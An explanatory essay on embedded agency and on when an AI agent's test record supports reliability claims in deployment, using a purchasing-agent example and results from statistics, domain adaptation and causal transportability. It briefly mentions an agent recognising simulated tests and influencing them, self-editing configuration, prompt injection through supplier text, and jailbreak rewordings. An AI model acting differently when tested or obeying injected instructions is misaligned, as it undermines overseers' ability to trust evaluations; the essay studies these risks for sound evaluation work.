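# Embedded agency and the gap between evaluation and deployment

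## What are an embedded agent, an evaluation domain and a reliability claim?

Embedded agency is a topic in the theory of rational action. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. Examples include a person, a robot, and a program that can change the files of the computer it runs on. Most of the classical mathematics of agents separates the agent from its environment, with a fixed set of messages passing between them. This includes much of decision theory, as well as reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An embedded agent has no such boundary, or at least nothing guarantees that the boundary stays where the theorist drew it.

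Developers routinely test an AI system before they release it and infer from the results how it will behave in use. This inference requires an assumption about where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

### The player outside the game

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce the classical picture of an agent through Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold in his head the game and every other game he might be playing, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself. Nothing in the game can change his brain, and he can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom".

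Agents like Alexei are dualistic. A dualistic agent is an idealised agent that stands outside its environment and exchanges only fixed inputs and outputs with it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also compares such an agent to a gamer, and specifies that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action from the record so far, stays fixed. The actions themselves can vary a great deal with what the agent observes. A dualistic agent can therefore learn, but the environment cannot change the agent's rule for learning.

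### AIXI, the ideal version of Alexei

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter formalized this picture in 2000 as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner that makes the best choice at each step, with no limit on computation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces its components to earlier thinkers. If an agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, Bellman's equation from decision theory determines how it should act. If it does not know them, a Bayesian replaces the true environment with a weighted mixture of candidates. The mixture includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, following Epicurus's teaching that one should discard no hypothesis consistent with the evidence. The weights reflect Ockham's preference for simple hypotheses, which Ray Solomonoff quantified by giving shorter programs higher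 weights.

In the form that Demski and Garrabrant give, AIXI's action at step *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum covers every program that, given the actions *a*, outputs exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*, and weights each one by 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>. The agent learns only by eliminating programs that contradict what it has already seen. The square bracket holds the total reward from step *k* to the end of the agent's life at step *m*. The sums and maxima in front alternate in chronological order. The sums average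 over what the environment may send back, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step. Hutter (2005), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likens this alternation to minimax search in games, where a program considers its own best move, then the opponent's, and so on.

For example, suppose one step remains and only two programs still fit the record, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the longer one, left gives 0 and right gives 10. The expected reward is then 8/9, about 0.89, for left and 10/9, about 1.11, for right. AIXI therefore presses right, even though it assigns a probability of only 1/9 to the program under which right is the better button.

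Under some assumptions AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but the weights it assigns to those environments matter a lot. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) recalls a result of Leike and Hutter about a "dogmatic" prior, which puts heavy weight on an environment where any departure from some arbitrary routine leads to zero reward forever. If the routine yields a tolerable reward, AIXI sticks to it and never finds out that something better was available.

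A computer can run every environment in the sum, but no computer could evaluate the AIXI formula exactly. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, AIXI has a harder level of incomputability than any environment it considers. It therefore cannot appear among its own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not in the sum, so any theorem that assumes it is there (the assumption of realizability) no longer applies.

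Finite agents have this problem too. An agent with an exact model of its environment has to store that model. If the agent is part of the environment, the model must also describe the agent in every detail, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. They know that nobody was ever going to run AIXI, but they defend studying it by comparing themselves to a computer scientist who studies an intractable model to understand something that also occurs in tractable ones. According to Hutter, one scaled-down approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are all games, so the agent's situation is close to Alexei's.

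(A warning about vocabulary: *Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment. There the word means only that the agent interacts with the environment. AIXI is the standard example of an agent that is not embedded in the sense that follows.)

### The agent inside the world

An embedded agent is a physical part of its environment, smaller than it and made of the same kind of parts. Emmy, the other character in Demski and Garrabrant, is an embedded agent. Unlike Alexei, who can act on his universe from outside and observe the result, she is part of the world she is trying to improve. She has no function into which she can feed alternative actions, because her decision is itself a fact about that world. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

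Four features set agents like her apart:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels. The world can affect Emmy by routes other than her eyes and ears, and it may contain copies of her, so that it becomes unclear which outputs count as hers.
- They are smaller than their environment. Emmy cannot store one fully accurate model of the world, let alone a large collection of candidates to choose from.
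- They can reason about themselves and change themselves. Emmy can improve her own way of thinking, and she can also damage it, or alter her goals without meaning to.
- They consist of the same sort of parts as everything else. Parts can break, and a part of Emmy that pursues some subgoal can end up working against the whole.

These are connected aspects of one situation. For example, Emmy can change herself because she has parts, and the world can contain copies of her because it is much larger than she is.

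Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, give the contrast a mathematical form. Write π for the agent's policy and ν for the environment. The probability of a whole record of actions *a* and percepts *e* (observations together with rewards) is then a product with two factors for every step:

$$P(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}, a_i)$$

Here *h*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> is everything that has passed between agent and environment before step *i*. The dualistic assumption is that π and ν are two separate programs, so that learning about one gives no information about the other. The product can be written without making this assumption. On this account, an embedded agent instead has beliefs about whole universes, each a single program that generates both the agent's actions and the environment's responses.

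That captures only part of Emmy's predicament. Meulemans and colleagues say they do not consider cases where the agent or its environment rewrites the agent's policy. An earlier model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further and reduced the agent to some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to cover every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence. The four features are best read as a description of what a theory would have to cover, and none of these proposals covers all of it in a form that a tester could use.

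### What a test record is supposed to show

Suppose a firm wants software to do its purchasing. It takes an AI agent, here a language model that can operate other programs, and gives it a supplier catalogue, a messaging tool, a ledger with the remaining budget and an order form. Before trusting the agent with money, the firm builds a simulated market and has it place 1,000 orders there. An order counts as harmful if it pays the wrong party, exceeds the budget or commits the firm to goods that nobody asked for. None of the simulated orders is harmful, so the firm connects the agent to a live account.

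The simulated market is the evaluation domain, meaning the inputs, tools, feedback and surroundings under which the firm tests the system. It includes the catalogue, but also how quickly simulated suppliers answer and whether anyone complains about late deliveries. The deployment environment is the part of the world where the firm uses the system, including whatever responds to the system. Here, that means real suppliers, their pricing software, the bank's fraud checks and the colleague who opens the parcels, among other things.

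A reliability claim is a statement that a system will fail no more than a stated amount under stated conditions of use. An example is "At most one order in 1,000 will be harmful while the purchasing agent buys office supplies from approved suppliers over the next three months." At 200 orders a day, the firm would be accepting up to one harmful order every five working days on average. "The purchasing agent is safe" is not a reliability claim because it gives neither an amount nor conditions.

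The record of 1,000 clean orders is a fact about the evaluation domain. The reliability claim is about the deployment environment. (Even with no difference between the two, a clean record would only put an upper bound on the failure rate, and the bound would be above zero.)

To infer live behaviour from the test results, the firm reasons as though it were testing Alexei. In the notation above, it has observed the product of π and ν<sub>test</sub> and wants to know about the product of π and ν<sub>live</sub>, so it holds π fixed and swaps the environment. It assumes that the system and the set of situations are both fixed, and that the test orders are a fair sample of those situations.

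Each of Emmy's features can undermine that reasoning. A supplier can steer the agent by writing a product description that works as an instruction. If the agent keeps notes from one order to the next, or can edit the configuration files it runs on, the system that places order 5,000 may follow a different rule from the system that passed the test. Another customer may be running the same model and bidding for the same stock. The firm's testers are also in Emmy's position, because their simulated market has to fit on a few computers inside the world it is meant to represent.

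How much this matters varies a good deal between systems. A frozen program that reads scanned invoices and outputs the total comes close to being a dualistic agent, because its answer to one invoice has little influence on the next. The purchasing agent is further from one, and Demski and Garrabrant expect dualism to become a worse approximation as AI systems become smarter. However, they present embedded agency as an intellectual puzzle and mostly decline to link particular puzzles to particular ways an AI system could fail. Their survey can help show that an evaluation assumes dualism, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether that assumption does any harm in a given case.

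### Is "distributional shift" the right name?

Machine learning calls the gap between test and use distribution shift. A distribution assigns probabilities to the situations that a system may meet, and it shifts when those probabilities differ between training or testing and use. Finn's lecture slides, *Tackling Distribution Shift through Pessimism, Adaptation, and Anticipation*, give the field's core assumption as an equation in which the training distribution equals the test distribution. Her examples of shift over time include language models and the prediction of flu from search queries. Going from evaluation to deployment involves the same assumption one stage later, that the simulated orders have the same distribution as the live ones.

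Demski and Garrabrant doubt that the term "distributional shift" fits embedded agents at all. Discussing capable learned systems that might notice and exploit a slight difference between training and deployment, they write that some shift will always be there, but that even calling it "distributional shift" seems wrong because the world is not i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Rolls of a die are i.i.d., since every roll has the same probabilities and no roll affects the next. An agent's purchases, however, can affect later ones. A large order for paper on Monday can empty a warehouse and raise the price on Tuesday, and a supplier who has dealt with the agent forty times knows something about how it haggles. If no single distribution lies behind the orders, it is hard to say what the live orders have shifted away from.

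For such an agent, the nearest equivalent to "no shift" is, in their view, an exact model of the whole future relevant to the goal that can be run repeatedly during training. For the purchasing agent, that would be a resettable replica of the suppliers, the bank and the firm's own staff, all reacting to the agent as they really will for as long as it holds the account.

The remark is only a few sentences long and gives no measurement to support its conclusion that developers must deal with "massive" shift. It also conflates the lack of independent draws with the lack of an exact, repeatable model. The lack of independent draws is no special problem for embedded agents. AIXI's hypothetical environments can respond to the entire history, and Meulemans and colleagues stress that Bayesian prediction of this kind can succeed without any i.i.d. assumption, so long as the truth is among the hypotheses.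 Embeddedness rules out the exact, repeatable model, because whoever builds it works inside the world with a small share of its resources. But the firm doesn't strictly need an exact model. A simulation could get the harmful orders right even if it were wrong about details such as the colour of the delivery vans.

The firm's 1,000 clean orders leave several questions open. How must the simulated market resemble the real one for the record to apply there, and what failure rate would the record then support? Can an agent whose model leaves out most of the world guarantee anything about its performance there? How well does the record predict the agent's behaviour once suppliers start to adapt to it? Could the agent recognise a simulated order or otherwise influence the test? If it had a fault that appeared only with real money, how many more simulated orders would it take to find the fault?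 How well have tests of this kind predicted behaviour in practice? What reliability claim could the firm defend?

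## When does a test result carry over to a different environment?

A test record is easiest to interpret when testing and use do not differ. Suppose the firm skips its simulated market and tests the purchasing agent on 1,000 orders drawn at random from those it will face in use. The agent carries them out, and none is harmful. If the agent stays the same from one order to the next and no order affects another, the firm can calculate how high the agent's failure rate might still be. The simulated market may violate any of these assumptions, so the firm also needs to know which differences it can correct for and which would make the record useless.

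### Independent orders from the real market

Let *p* be the agent's true rate of harmful orders. One order passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent orders all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the true rate were 1%, a clean run of 1,000 orders would have a probability of about 1 in 23,000, and the firm could dismiss that rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability would be 37%, and a clean run would surprise nobody. By convention, statisticians draw the line where the probability of a clean run falls to 5%:

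$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.0030$$

The firm's 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.3%, or three harmful orders in 1,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit for a sample of size *n* is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who might conclude that a procedure carries no risk of a disastrous complication because they have not yet had one.

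The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. To get that probability, the firm would have to say how plausible it found each rate before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends doing so, and warns that using a cautious upper limit may lead to a worse decision later. Suppose human clerks place harmful orders at a rate of 0.2%. A firm that treats 0.3% as the agent's rate will keep the clerks, even if everything else it knows suggests that the agent's rate is nearer 0.05%.

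To claim the rate it wanted, at most one failure in 1,000 orders, the firm needs 2,995 orders without a failure. This test is demanding, because an agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the claimed maximum, would pass it only 22% of the time. If there are failures, the firm can use the general form of the calculation, the Clopper–Pearson limit. For one failure in 1,000 orders, that limit is about 0.47%.

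The number of test cases needed to certify an error rate depends mostly on how far the true rate is below the claimed limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this number for systems that act only when they are confident enough and otherwise defer to a person. Suppose a developer wants to certify an error rate of at most 10%, with a 5% risk of a false certificate, and the true error rate is 5%. To have an 80% chance of getting the certificate, the developer needs 179 cases on which the system acted. Certifying fifty groups separately, such as fifty different tools, takes 450 cases per group if the overall risk of any false certificate stays at 5%. If the true error rate is 9% instead, each group needs 13,407 cases.

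### When the mix of orders changes

The firm's actual test orders came from a simulation, and its testers chose what to include. Suppose they included few unusual suppliers, such as new, foreign or badly organised ones, although the agent will often deal with them in live use. The agent is much worse at handling these suppliers.

| Kind of supplier | Failure rate | Share of test orders | Share of live orders | Weight (live ÷ test) |
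| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Unusual | 5% | 1% | 10% | 10 |

The agent's overall failure rate in the test is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%. In live use it is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, about four times as high, although its failure rate with each kind of supplier is the same. At 200 orders a day, that is about six harmful orders in a five-day week instead of one or two. The agent would still complete 1,000 simulated orders without a failure about 22% of the time. The firm would then calculate its upper limit of 0.3%, which is correct for the simulated market but below the 0.59% failure rate in the real one.

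If the firm knows the live shares, it can correct for the difference by reweighting its test results, without placing a live order. It multiplies each result by the ratio in the last column of the table, so one unusual test order counts as much as eleven routine ones. Suppose the firm ran 100,000 simulated orders, with 99 failures among 99,000 routine orders and 50 failures among 1,000 unusual ones. The raw failure rate is 149 in 100,000. After reweighting, the routine failures count as 90 and the unusual failures as 500, which gives a live rate of 590 in 100,000, or 0.59%.

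The method is much less useful with 1,000 simulated orders. Only about ten of them involve unusual suppliers, and an agent that fails on 5% of such orders gets all ten right with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. The reweighted estimate then includes no failures from unusual suppliers. A single failure among the ten would add a full percentage point, so the estimate can't match the true contribution of half a percentage point.

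A valid upper limit has to reflect this. The limit for a clean run of ten orders is 26%, so the ten unusual orders rule out very little. If the firm calculates separate limits for routine and unusual orders, allows each a 2.5% chance of error and combines them in the live proportions, it gets an upper limit of about 3.4% on the live failure rate. This method is crude, and a sharper one might lower the limit somewhat, but 3.4% is more than ten times the 0.3% that the same clean record seemed to support.

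Large weights generally cause this problem. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) derives scores for language models under whatever mix of prompts a developer expects in deployment, and its formula for the sampling error squares the weights. An unusual order with a weight of 10 therefore adds 100 times as much to the uncertainty as an order with a weight of 1. Testing more of the cases that matter is the better remedy. With 59 unusual orders, the firm would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and it could drop a few hundred routine orders to make room for them. But it would have to know beforehand that unusual suppliers were the ones to worry about.

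Reweighting is impossible if some live orders are of a kind that never appears in the test, because their weight would have zero in its denominator. The method therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of situation met in use has some probability of appearing in the tests. The formulas in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* include this condition explicitly. Without overlap, the firm can only bound how much the untested orders add to the overall failure rate. If they make up 2% of live orders, they add between 0 and, at worst, 2 percentage points, and the test record gives no reason to prefer any number in that range.

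### When the same order has a different outcome

So far, only the mix of orders has changed. The agent has failed on 5% of orders from unusual suppliers in both markets. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift, which means that the probabilities of the inputs differ but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same.

The same inputs can also lead to different outcomes. Suppose real suppliers on routine orders sometimes send messages with new bank details, and some of these messages are fraudulent, but the simulation contained only genuine ones. The agent's failure rate on routine orders might then be 1% instead of 0.1%, and the live rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Reweighting would still give 0.59%, and a bigger simulation would only make that estimate more precise.

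*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a pair of cases that show how badly this can go. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and a learner must predict whether its label is 0 or 1, using a rule that predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. To put numbers on the construction, suppose the training inputs are spread evenly, with the label 0 for those between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 for the rest. In use, every input lies between 0.9 and 1. A learner that reweights its training data will use only that top tenth, where the training labels are all 1, and will always predict 1. A learner that doesn't reweight will set its threshold at 0.7 and misclassify only the top tenth of the training inputs, for which it predicts 0.

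Reweighting gives a perfect rule if the deployment labels are 1 and a rule that is always wrong if they are 0, while the plain method does the reverse. The training data and the unlabelled deployment inputs are identical in both cases, so no learner could use them to tell the cases apart. The same holds for a tester who reweights test results. Telling them apart would require outcomes from deployment or some independent reason to think that the labels haven't changed.

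Whether a difference between two settings counts as a change in the inputs depends on what the firm records. If nobody had noted which suppliers were unusual, the orders would have looked the same in both markets, and the rise from 0.149% to 0.59% would have looked like a change in outcomes. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) similarly divide distribution shift in language models into observable and unobservable parts, and argue that the established corrections deal only with the observable part. For the unobservable part, they calculate bounds on worst-case performance, which depend on how strongly the unrecorded variables affect the outcome. An evaluator has to assume how strong this effect is, although some labelled data from the target setting would help to estimate it.

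Recording everything would not solve the problem either. If the firm describes each order by its full text, almost no live order will match a test order, so there is almost no overlap. If it uses only two categories, overlap is easy to achieve, but the firm must then assume that simulated and real suppliers in the same category are equally difficult. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* makes a related point about covariate shift. When no input appears in both samples, any set of labels is consistent with the assumption that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in both, so the assumption can be true without helping to predict outcomes in one sample from the other.

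### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how much worse a system can do in a new setting, without assuming that the outcomes stay the same. Their theorem is about classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes. The purchasing agent does much more than that, but it could contain a classifier, such as a filter that labels each supplier's message as genuine or fraudulent. Write *S* for the source domain, where the firm has labelled examples, and *T* for the target domain, where it wants to use the filter. For every classifier *h* in a chosen class *H*,

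$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda$$

Here ε is the error rate in each domain. The divergence *d* measures how differently the two domains can make two classifiers in *H* disagree. Take any two of them and find the proportion of inputs on which they disagree, first among source inputs and then among target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those proportions that any pair in *H* can produce. The last term, λ, belongs to the single classifier that does best across both domains together, and is the sum of its error rates in the two. (In the full theorem there is one more term, for the sampling error in an estimate of the divergence.)

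The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h*\*. In the target domain, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate there is at most their rate in the source domain plus half the divergence. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of *h* in the target domain is therefore at most its error in the source domain, plus half the divergence, plus the error rates of *h*\* in the two domains.

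Suppose the filter has the failure rates in the table above, 0.1% for routine suppliers and 5% for unusual ones, so its source error is 0.149%. Unusual suppliers send 1% of the source messages and 10% of the target messages, so if *H* contains two classifiers that disagree about exactly those suppliers, half the divergence is 9 percentage points. The bound is then 9.149% plus λ, while the true target error is 0.59%. The bound is loose because it has to hold for any classifier in *H*, including one that gets every unusual message wrong.

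Ben-David and colleagues found much the same with real data. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen goods and clothing. When they went from books or DVDs to clothing, the distance term alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of a coin toss. They had said in advance that they had far too little data for a meaningful number, so they used the theory for comparisons instead, and it worked fairly well. Classifiers trained on more distant kinds of product made more errors on clothing, and the theory was a good guide to balancing plentiful source data against scarce target data.

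The terms also differ in what the firm can know before deployment:

- It can estimate the source error from labelled tests.
- To estimate the divergence, it needs inputs from the target domain, but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, on the principle that domains are far apart if they are easy to tell apart. This gives only a lower estimate of the divergence, since finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable. The firm could use messages that suppliers sent to its human buyers, provided that suppliers will write to the agent in the same way.
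- It cannot measure λ, because that requires correct labels from the target domain. Anyone who had enough of those could measure the target error directly and would not need the bound. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible, because words of praise are much the same for a frying pan and a novel.

That assumption would be much less safe for the filter. Suppose that 2% of messages in both markets announce new bank details, and that these messages look identical but are all genuine in the simulation and all fraudulent in reality. Any classifier must be wrong about them in one market or the other, so λ is at least 2%. The divergence can still be zero, because the messages themselves are the same.

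*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that no method can do without the two extra terms if the learner has no labels from the target domain. Even if covariate shift holds, neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success. For example, the source inputs could sit at the odd positions on a very fine ruler, all labeled 0, and the target inputs at the even positions, all labeled 1. No position has two labels, so covariate shift holds, and the two sets of inputs lie almost on top of each other. But a rule that is perfect on the source is wrong about nearly every target input. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* reaches a similar conclusion, except when the learner has strong prior knowledge about the task or a prohibitively large training sample.

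These are worst-case results, and real suppliers aren't arranged to make a classifier fail. People routinely apply what they have learned in one setting to another, but they usually have some reason to expect the new setting to resemble the old one. The bound can account for that knowledge only through λ.

### What a causal diagram adds

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who work on causal inference, developed a way to write such knowledge down. In *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) they observe that the literature on generalising from experiments consists mostly of "threats", lists of things that might go wrong. Researchers like to cite threats because it makes them look prudent, whereas stating the assumptions that would justify a conclusion invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to supply these assumptions. They call a causal effect transportable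 if one can calculate its value in the new setting from experiments in the old setting and observations in both.

Their main example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment *x* on an outcome *y* in each age group *z*. The investigators want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, then

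$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\; P^*(z)$$

The asterisk marks New York. The expression *do*(*x*) means that someone sets *x*, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The firm's simulation is an experiment in this sense because every order goes to the agent, and no clerk picks out the difficult ones first. Here *x* is the use of the agent, *y* is a harmful order and *z* is the kind of supplier. The formula then gives 0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1 = 0.59%, which is the same reweighting as before.

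The new element is a test for whether the formula applies. The investigator draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and adds a square node, *S*, pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. For Los Angeles and New York, *S* points to age. It does not point to the outcome, because the investigator assumes that people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. More generally, the formula holds if some set of recorded variables that the treatment cannot affect screens off *S* from the outcome. This means that for someone who knows those variables and the treatment, knowing the city gives no further information about the outcome. If the investigator has to draw an arrow from *S* straight to the outcome, no recorded variable can screen it off.

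For the purchasing agent, an arrow from *S* to the kind of supplier doesn't prevent the test result from carrying over. The fraudulent bank details require an arrow from *S* to the harmful order itself, unless the firm can record something that accounts for the whole difference, such as whether a message asks for a change of account. The firm has to decide which case applies in order to draw the diagram.

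Pearl and Bareinboim give two examples in which the simple formula is wrong. In one, the investigators didn't record age and have only language proficiency, which correlates with age but doesn't influence the treatment or the outcome. Proficiency differs between the cities. If the ages are the same and New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. If the difference in proficiency reflects a difference in age, the result needs adjusting. The recorded data can be identical in both situations, so the investigators can't work out which correction to use by statistical analysis of the data alone. Many of the categories in which a tester sorts cases are proxies of this sort. For instance, a foreign supplier may be difficult because it is new to the firm and nobody has checked its details, not because it is foreign.

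In the other example, *z* is something that the treatment itself changes, like a patient's cholesterol level. The weights then have to be the probabilities of *z* under the treatment in the new setting, *P*\*(*z* | *do*(*x*)), instead of the probabilities that held there before. This matters a good deal for an agent. If the firm assigns suppliers to orders, it can take the live shares from its past purchases. If the agent picks the suppliers and tends to go for the cheapest, it may deal with unusual suppliers far more often than the human buyers did, and past purchases give the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim show how to get the right ones by observing people in the new population who already take the treatment. Before deployment, the firm has no such observations, because the agent has never bought anything in the real market. (The agent's purchases may also change the market, which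 is a further problem.)

For average effects of this kind, Bareinboim and Pearl proved that their general criterion is both sufficient and necessary, so if it fails, no other calculation from the same diagram and data will succeed. But the method depends on the diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that the analyst must already know, at least roughly, where the two settings may differ, which takes more knowledge than drawing a diagram for either setting alone. They also leave aside errors from small samples, so a firm with a perfect diagram but only ten unusual test orders might still not know its live failure rate.

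### Three conditions for a safety test

The conditions so far come from medicine, statistics and the theory of classification. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar conditions to red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system do something harmful. According to Kaur, a test supports a conclusion about deployment only if three requirements hold: statistical sufficiency, distributional validity and structural generalisation.

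Statistical sufficiency means that the sample is large enough for the claim in question. Zero harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, put an upper limit of 0.57% on a model's harm rate. That is enough to show that the rate is below 1%, which takes 299 clean results. But showing that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one whose rate is 1% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

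These figures assume that the prompts are independent, which is rarely true of test sets because people often build them by varying a few dozen templates. If the firm's 1,000 orders came from 40 scenarios with 25 variations each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction would divide the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 1,000 orders would then be equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur cautions that using the corrected size in the formula gives only an approximation.

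The unit of measurement also matters. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early language model from Anthropic, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the harm rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is more relevant to users because they receive individual responses.

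Distributional validity means that the test inputs represent the inputs in deployment. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures may all occur in situations that are very common in deployment but very rare in testing. Kaur also measured how similar two red-team sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are to 9,089 real user queries. On a scale based on shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts and 0.057 between test prompts and user queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. This gap is weaker evidence of a problem than it appears, because most users are not trying to get a model to do harm, so a good set of hostile prompts should differ from ordinary queries. The test prompts need to be compared with those of real attackers, but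 Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

Structural generalisation means that passing the test reflects a lasting property of the system rather than familiarity with the particular items. Models have answered requests they normally refuse when researchers put the request in the past tense, translated it, encoded it or presented it as role-play. The purchasing agent might ignore an instruction in a product description to pay a different account, but obey the same instruction in a delivery note written in Dutch. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistently a model behaves across rewordings and how much worse it does against new kinds of attack.

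This requirement would be largely redundant if the firm could meet the other two completely. A large random sample of fresh live orders would include Dutch delivery notes as often as the agent will meet them, and the agent's reasons for handling them correctly would not affect the failure rate. Structural generalisation matters because nobody can draw such a sample before deployment, and because fraudsters will look for wording that gets past the agent. The firm therefore needs a reason to believe that the agent recognises fraudulent instructions as fraudulent, and more test items in the old style do not provide one.

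## What can an agent guarantee in a world larger than its model of it?

In live use, the purchasing agent will face orders unlike any in the test. How it handles them depends on its world model, its representation of how the environment behaves. This model leaves out nearly everything, including the fire that will close a supplier's warehouse next month and the fraudster who has been studying the firm's invoices. Most of the strong mathematical results about agents that learn from experience assume that the agent's model includes a correct description of its environment, which an embedded agent can't rely on. One guarantee about its predictions holds without this assumption, but it protects the agent less than one might hope.

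### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses a learner considers. For a Bayesian, this means that the truth has a nonzero prior probability. Meulemans and colleagues restate a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If the assumption holds, then with probability one the learner's probabilities for everything it could observe from now on converge to the true ones. The environment may keep changing, since a hypothesis can describe how it changes. But the theorem covers only the futures that follow from the agent's own policy, so the agent may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

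An embedded agent is too small to hold a complete description of a world that contains it. More memory would not always help, because the truth can depend on what the agent believes. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the builders of an unfinished road will look at a map of it and then build a different route, so no map they see can be correct.

Two agents that learn about each other can have a similar problem. Suppose each has a list of policies that the other might follow, and works out its own best policy given that list. This policy may be missing from the other agent's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues point out that these additions may never end, so the lists have to be consistent with each other from the start.

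A small agent could still have the right hypothesis in one sense, by knowing the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule doesn't help such an agent much, because the rule adjusts the weight of a hypothesis according to the probability of the latest observation under that hypothesis, and the agent can't calculate that probability.

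### The guarantee that survives

Suppose a learner has to give a probability to each outcome before it happens. Its loss is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It loses one bit if *p* is 1/2 and two bits if *p* is 1/4.

A Bayesian predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses. Write *w*(*h*) for the prior probability of hypothesis *h*, and *h*(*x*) for the probability that *h* gives to the whole record *x*. The mixture includes *w*(*h*)*h*(*x*) as one of its terms, and no term is negative, so

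$$m(x) = \sum_{h'} w(h')\,h'(x) \;\ge\; w(h)\,h(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log\frac{1}{m(x)} \;\le\; \log\frac{1}{h(x)} + \log\frac{1}{w(h)}$$

The left side of the second inequality is the learner's total loss over the record. It exceeds the total loss of any hypothesis *h* by at most log(1/*w*(*h*)). With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the learner loses at most about 10 bits more than the best of them, however long the record is.

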